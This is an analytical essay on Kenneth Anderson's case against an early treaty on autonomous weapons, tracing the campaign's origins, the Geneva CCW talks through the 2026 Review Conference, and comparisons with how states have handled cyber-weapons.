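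The claim that old methods shaped the new campaign explains its membership more convincingly than its timing or demands. Two other weapons campaigns were still under way in 2012, so staff already had plenty of work. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen say that the scientists of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control wanted regulation, while the advocacy groups preferred a ban because it suited their expertise. Yet the scientists' founding statement in 2009 had already proposed discussing a prohibition. The new campaign also could not use all the old methods. Laura Boillot, a campaigner at Article 36, told the researchers that the landmine and cluster munition campaigns had relied heavily on victims' experiences, which was impossible for weapons nobody had used.

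### Why the network passed over cyber-weapons

The Red Cross speech is the closest thing to a direct comparison between AWS and cyber-weapons. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen point out that its speaker, Jakob Kellenberger, discussed cyberwarfare and drones before AWS. The disarmament network took up neither of those. Kellenberger was not especially alarmed about AWS. He said that nobody had yet turned such systems into weapons, that their ability to distinguish civilians would depend on their sensors and programming, and that they might cause less incidental harm than conventional weapons. A mention by the Red Cross's president was therefore not enough to launch a campaign. Carpenter can answer that the decisive step was adoption by Human Rights Watch, but that does not explain why it adopted one issue and not the other.

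Neither study was designed to answer that. All six weapons in the 2019 study attracted campaigns, so it cannot show how they differ from weapons that did not. Campaigners experienced in seeking bans could in principle have sought one on malware. Carpenter's approach suits Anderson's question better, because she examines neglected causes. In World Politics Review's *The Politics of Advocacy*, she asks why campaigners chose AWS over depleted uranium munitions, which critics say have harmed the health of thousands, or drones, which the public already knew about. But her book's detailed case studies do not include cyber-weapons.

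Part of the explanation may be that a killer robot is easy to picture. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen list the lack of a simple, catchy message among the things that made AWS an unlikely target, which is odd given that the campaign was named after killer robots. Critics at the time thought the message was far too catchy. Wittes (2013), in *Greg McNeal on Human Rights Watch and "Killer Robots"*, quotes the law professor Greg McNeal, who accused Human Rights Watch of using scare tactics on a complex subject. Tom Malinowski of Human Rights Watch had said the wording of one letter to supporters was a fundraising appeal, but McNeal showed that the organisation's experts used the same language. Malware has no comparable image, and no group of established weapons campaigners wanted to work on it, whereas Richard Moyes, later a co-founder of Article 36, had been interested in a ban on autonomous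 weapons since 2008. Both points are inferences, but they fit the evidence better than the idea that Human Rights Watch might have picked either issue.

### Anderson's own past in arms advocacy

Anderson had worked at Human Rights Watch. The organization's *The Arms Project*, a record of its work on weapons in 1993, lists him as the project's director. The project's Washington director was Stephen Goose, who edited *Losing Humanity* nearly twenty years later. Biographies differ on when Anderson started. Crimes of War's *Ken Anderson* gives his term as 1992 to 1994, while Carnegie Council's *Kenneth Anderson* puts him in charge of the arms division from 1991. The later date is more likely, because the project began only in September 1992.

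Under Anderson, the project worked for a worldwide ban on the production, stockpiling, transfer and use of landmines. It published a 500-page book on them with Physicians for Human Rights, and in May 1993 it co-sponsored a meeting in London where non-governmental organisations planned their strategy. He helped build the movement whose methods and alliances the campaign against AWS later used.

This does not make his position inconsistent, since he regards landmines as a different kind of weapon from AWS. But his view of the campaigners had changed well before AWS became an issue. In *The Ottawa Convention Banning Landmines*, Anderson (2000) disputed the popular belief that the landmine treaty had made international law more democratic. He denied that international advocacy groups represented people "from below" and argued that the process had strengthened a global elite at the expense of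 democracy, which he thought possible only at a local level. His suggestion in 2016 that European governments were following a cause chosen by Human Rights Watch continues that criticism. His experience makes him a well-informed critic, but he also has a long-standing quarrel with the campaigners, and the 2016 article does not mention that he worked at Human Rights Watch.

### How other scholars received the article

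The article appears to have drawn no sustained reply. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen do not list it in their references, though they also began by asking why campaigners had chosen a weapon that did not yet exist. Anderson's work with Matthew Waxman seems better known. Hollis, writing in the same journal issue as Anderson's article, describes the disagreement over a ban by contrasting an essay by Anderson and Waxman with *Losing Humanity*.

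The lack of a reply matters most for Anderson's own contribution, the comparison with cyber-weapons. Political scientists have used interviews and network data to study the rise of AWS, but not to study why no campaign formed against cyber-weapons.

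## Whether to wait before writing a treaty

Anderson thinks states have handled cyber-weapons sensibly, by exchanging views and comparing practice without starting a treaty, and he advises them to do the same with AWS. States committed to LOAC would first develop particular weapons and put each through a legal weapons review. They would share enough of the results with friends and allies for common standards to form. They would then sound out other states, making clear that the talks were provisional and that nobody was drafting international law. They would consider a treaty only if broad agreement emerged. Anderson expects the conditions for useful regulation to be "many years down the road", and he considers even informal discussions premature if they are part of a treaty process.

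Anderson's main reason for waiting is that good rules come from the details of design, performance and reliability that weapons reviewers examine. With no weapons to examine, diplomats could write only abstract principles. He expects such a treaty to be futile, and fears it might permanently derail the search for stable rules. He also thinks a total ban would deprive careful states of the technology's benefits while less scrupulous ones carried on, perhaps in secret, with little pressure to make their weapons discriminating. Finally, he argues that states speak less openly once they suspect a treaty is coming, which keeps "best practices and shared standards" from emerging.

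The last reason is a problem for Anderson's own plan. If the talks could end in a treaty, governments will know from the start how others might later use what they say, even if the talks are called provisional. Anderson also stresses that the plan needs leading states to share information about their weapons, but those states have the most to hide.

### The case for acting early

Human Rights Watch and its partners at Harvard Law School argue that AWS have to be banned before they exist, because it will be much harder to persuade governments to give them up once they have invested in the weapons and organised their forces around them.

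Anderson's account of cyber-weapons supports this argument. He thinks states are wary of a cyber treaty partly because they already have the weapons. If he is right, waiting until states have AWS will make them wary of an AWS treaty too, and they may refuse to join. Anderson could answer that they would at least know what they were agreeing to by then, whereas the drafters of an early treaty may misunderstand the weapon.

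Campaigners' favourite precedent is the ban on blinding lasers, which states adopted as a protocol to the CCW in 1995. Rosert and Sauer (2020), in *How (not) to stop the killer robots*, describe it as preventive and as the only outright weapon ban that states have negotiated within the CCW. Armed forces in roughly thirty countries had shown interest in lasers. When the subject came up in the 1970s, diplomats treated it as a matter for the future, less urgent than napalm. Sweden and Switzerland took up the idea of a ban in 1986, and the International Committee of the Red Cross followed in 1989, relying on expert evidence instead of public shaming. Supporters could describe the injury exactly, as sudden, permanent blindness that no treatment or prosthesis could relieve.

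The protocol forbids lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, but leaves armies free to use lasers to measure distances or guide munitions. This is a concrete rule, so Anderson is wrong that a treaty written before a weapon is in service can contain only sweeping principles. However, the drafters knew what a blinding laser would do to an eye, while nobody can describe the effect of an AWS in the same way because it depends on the sensors, the programming and the place of use. States also gave up little of military value in 1995, whereas autonomy offers speed and resistance to jamming.

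The political scientists Rosert and Sauer want binding rules on AWS but thought the campaign had a poor strategy. Campaigners had copied earlier campaigns, arguing that the weapons could not distinguish civilians from fighters and demanding a treaty to prohibit them. That approach worked for landmines, but autonomy is a function that engineers can add to many kinds of weapon, so states cannot ban it as a category. It is also less clear that AWS would break the basic rules of LOAC. Rosert and Sauer advised campaigners to argue from human dignity, to ask for a duty to keep human control instead of a ban, and to press for majority voting inside the CCW.

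They largely agree with Anderson about the nature of autonomy. Their remedy is less open than a ban to his complaint about abstraction, because diplomats can set duties for commanders without knowing exactly what future machines will look like. But his other objection, that a duty of human control might rule out a weapon that would kill fewer civilians, still applies.

### Ten years of talks in Geneva

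In December 2016 the CCW's members replaced their informal meetings with a formal Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on "lethal autonomous weapons systems" (LAWS), the UN's name for AWS. Its early results were as general as Anderson had expected. In 2019 the members endorsed eleven guiding principles, including that LOAC applies fully to these weapons and that people remain responsible for decisions to use them. *Russia and US continue to block concrete measures*, an account by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that monitors the talks, describes the two countries objecting at one session even to references to human control.

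The experts who met in 2020 and 2021 could not agree on a report, according to dig.watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS' work*. In December 2021, the members' Review Conference told the group to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", as quoted in UNODA (2022), a document from the UN's disarmament office. Stop Killer Robots, as the campaign now calls itself, said this fell "shockingly short" of what was needed.

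The talks became more specific in May 2023, when the group agreed that states should, where necessary, limit the types of target an AWS can attack and the duration, area and scale of its operation. These limits are far from technical standards, but they would make a practical difference to a commander. Later that year the members told the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (UNODA, 2025). An instrument may be a treaty or something weaker.

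The GGE on LAWS moved slowly, with the kind of caution Anderson had predicted. Its draft from December 2025, *Rolling text* (2025), describes an AWS in terms close to the usual definition. After more than a decade of meetings, even that working description was provisional, on the understanding that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus".

Many governments were nevertheless ready to go further. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that considered the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later more than 70 did, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). In *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*, Le Poidevin (2026) reported the group chair's warning that technology would overtake states if they waited. The group adopted its final report by consensus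 on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript of the chair's remarks to delegates.

Support was also broad in the UN General Assembly, which decides by majority but whose resolutions on weapons do not bind states. Its first resolution on AWS passed in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions, and a second passed a year later by 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions. The United States voted for both, then against another in 2025. On 29 October 2026, 163 states voted for the latest resolution in committee, according to Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*.

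The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 with two proposals. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027 (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). The Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer, who was to chair the relevant committee, suggested 30 days over two years and a draft by 2028. Midway through the week, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a legally binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

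The conference agreed only that its members would "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, with no commitment to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which relays a Guardian report, quotes the phrase as "to elaborate by consensus" and attributes the outcome to Russian objections. Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026) reproduces a Swiss news summary that names the United States among the opponents. It also reproduces a Swiss government statement welcoming "a significant step forward".

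Both reactions are understandable. The 2021 mandate already used the verb "elaborate" and required consensus, but the object of the work has changed from "possible measures" in 2021 to "elements of an instrument" in 2023 and an instrument in 2026. The instrument's legal force is as undecided in 2026 as it was in 2023.

### Futility or the consensus rule

Anderson predicted that a treaty would be futile because its drafters would have no experience to draw on. There is no treaty, so nobody can test that prediction. Lack of experience is also a weak explanation for why the talks have failed to produce one. Cluster munitions had been in use for decades, and their effects on civilians were well documented, yet the CCW's members failed in 2011 to agree on a protocol about them. They had also failed to agree on a full ban on landmines. In both cases, willing states wrote a treaty elsewhere. The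 CCW has placed no new restriction on a weapon since 1996, although a 2003 protocol deals with clearing unexploded munitions.

The consensus rule lets a few states stop the rest. ABC News reports that Russia, like the United States, wants more freedom to develop these weapons, which would give them a reason to use the rule this way. This fits the warning from Human Rights Watch that owners of the weapons will resist a ban. It also suggests that there may never have been a time when a ban would have been easy, since both governments were resisting strong language before the cheap autonomous drones of the war in Ukraine appeared.

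Majority voting would probably produce a treaty. A General Assembly vote led to the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it. An AWS treaty made this way might likewise bind mainly countries without advanced AWS, which is close to Anderson's fear about less scrupulous states. Members can also leave when a threat grows, as Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, all neighbours of Russia, decided to do with the landmine treaty in 2025. Such treaties can still influence countries that have not joined by making a weapon disreputable, but that influence is hard to measure and would be weaker for software that nobody can see.

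Anderson's alternative, standards shared among friendly states, has not done much better. The closest example is a political declaration on military AI that the United States launched in February 2023 and more than fifty states have endorsed. These states commit to conducting legal reviews, testing their systems, training the people who use them and keeping the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Russia and China have not joined. At a separate summit on military AI in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries attending supported a joint declaration, and the United States and China did not.

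These commitments are as general as the treaty principles Anderson dismissed. They do not set an acceptable error rate or a common test for recognising civilians, though allies may share more in private. Weapons that select their own targets have already killed people, yet the public record contains no detailed standards of the kind he hoped reviews would produce. He could fairly say that ten years is within his "many years", but the weapons have spread faster than he assumed, so armies are making their choices before the standards exist.

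### Cyber-weapons as a model of caution

Anderson's example of the patient approach is the *Tallinn Manual*, published in 2013. NATO's cyber defence centre in Estonia invited a group of legal experts, led by Michael Schmitt, to set out how existing law applies to cyber-warfare. A second edition in 2017 covered peacetime operations as well, and work on a third began in 2021. Anderson thought the manual might one day become the basis of a treaty. Governments instead consult it as a reference book and dispute some of what it says, and dozens have since published their own views on how international law applies to cyber-operations.

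Important disagreements remain. Most of the manual's experts held that data is not legally an "object", so that merely deleting civilian records would not count as attacking a civilian object. Other lawyers and some governments reject that reading. France holds that hacking another country's systems can violate that country's sovereignty, while Britain denies that sovereignty is a separate rule that hacking can break.

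Some states were also more interested in a cyber treaty than Anderson suggests. Russia first raised the subject in the UN General Assembly in 1998. In 2011 it joined China, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan in proposing a code of conduct that included a pledge not to spread "information weapons", and it published a draft convention the same year. In 2023 it presented a new outline for a UN convention. Western governments distrusted these plans, partly because Russia's idea of information security covers content as well as computer systems, and so could justify censorship. Anderson's "little or no appetite" therefore fairly describes the United States and its allies, but not all states.

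Russia eventually got a treaty on a related subject, cybercrime. The UN General Assembly adopted the convention in December 2024, after a process that Russia had started. It requires governments to outlaw hacking by criminals and to help one another investigate it, but does not limit the cyber-weapons of their armed forces.

The UN has addressed state conduct in cyberspace through voluntary norms. In 2015 experts from twenty countries, including Russia, China and the United States, agreed on eleven, including one that states should not intentionally damage another country's critical infrastructure in breach of international law. The next group of experts failed to agree in 2017, and for a time the UN ran two rival processes, one proposed by Russia and the other by the United States. A single working group, open to all members, finished its final report by consensus in July 2025 and created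 a permanent forum, the Global Mechanism, which was due to hold its first organisational session by March 2026, according to dig.watch.

The norms have produced little visible restraint. In December 2015, a few months after the experts agreed on them, Russian hackers cut off electricity to more than 200,000 customers in western Ukraine. The NotPetya attack followed in 2017, and in February 2022 Russia disabled a satellite network that served Ukraine's armed forces, also cutting off civilian users elsewhere in Europe. The norms were meant mainly for peacetime, and a state can always argue that an attack was lawful. They have been more useful after attacks, when governments cite them as a common standard in accusing or sanctioning the attacker.

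A narrower agreement may have had more effect. In September 2015 the United States and China agreed not to hack for trade secrets for commercial advantage, and security companies then saw fewer Chinese intrusions. However, the decline had started before the agreement, and American officials later accused China of breaking it. Anderson favours this kind of direct dealing between governments, although the agreement concerned espionage, not weapons.

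States sought binding rules for AWS and mostly avoided them for cyber-weapons, and after ten years neither approach has produced a treaty limiting the weapons. Both sets of talks work by consensus, and in both the leading military powers have avoided committing themselves. This makes it hard to blame haste for the lack of agreement on AWS. It also weakens the case for using the cyber talks as a model, because those slower talks have produced a shared vocabulary and a permanent forum, but few limits that determined attackers have respected.

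AI will make cyber-weapons even harder to limit. In 2025 some researchers argued that a ban on military AI cyber agents would fail because compliance is so difficult to verify. A government can copy an agent in minutes and hide it on an ordinary server, so inspectors can't count agents the way they count missiles. A government may also use the same program to test its own defences and to break into foreign networks.

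States have sometimes accepted treaties that nobody could verify. The 1972 convention on biological weapons has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a large weapons programme after joining it. That history supports the researchers' pessimism about banning possession. A rule against particular uses, such as attacks on hospitals, would need less inspection because the damage is often visible, but investigators would still have to establish who was responsible.
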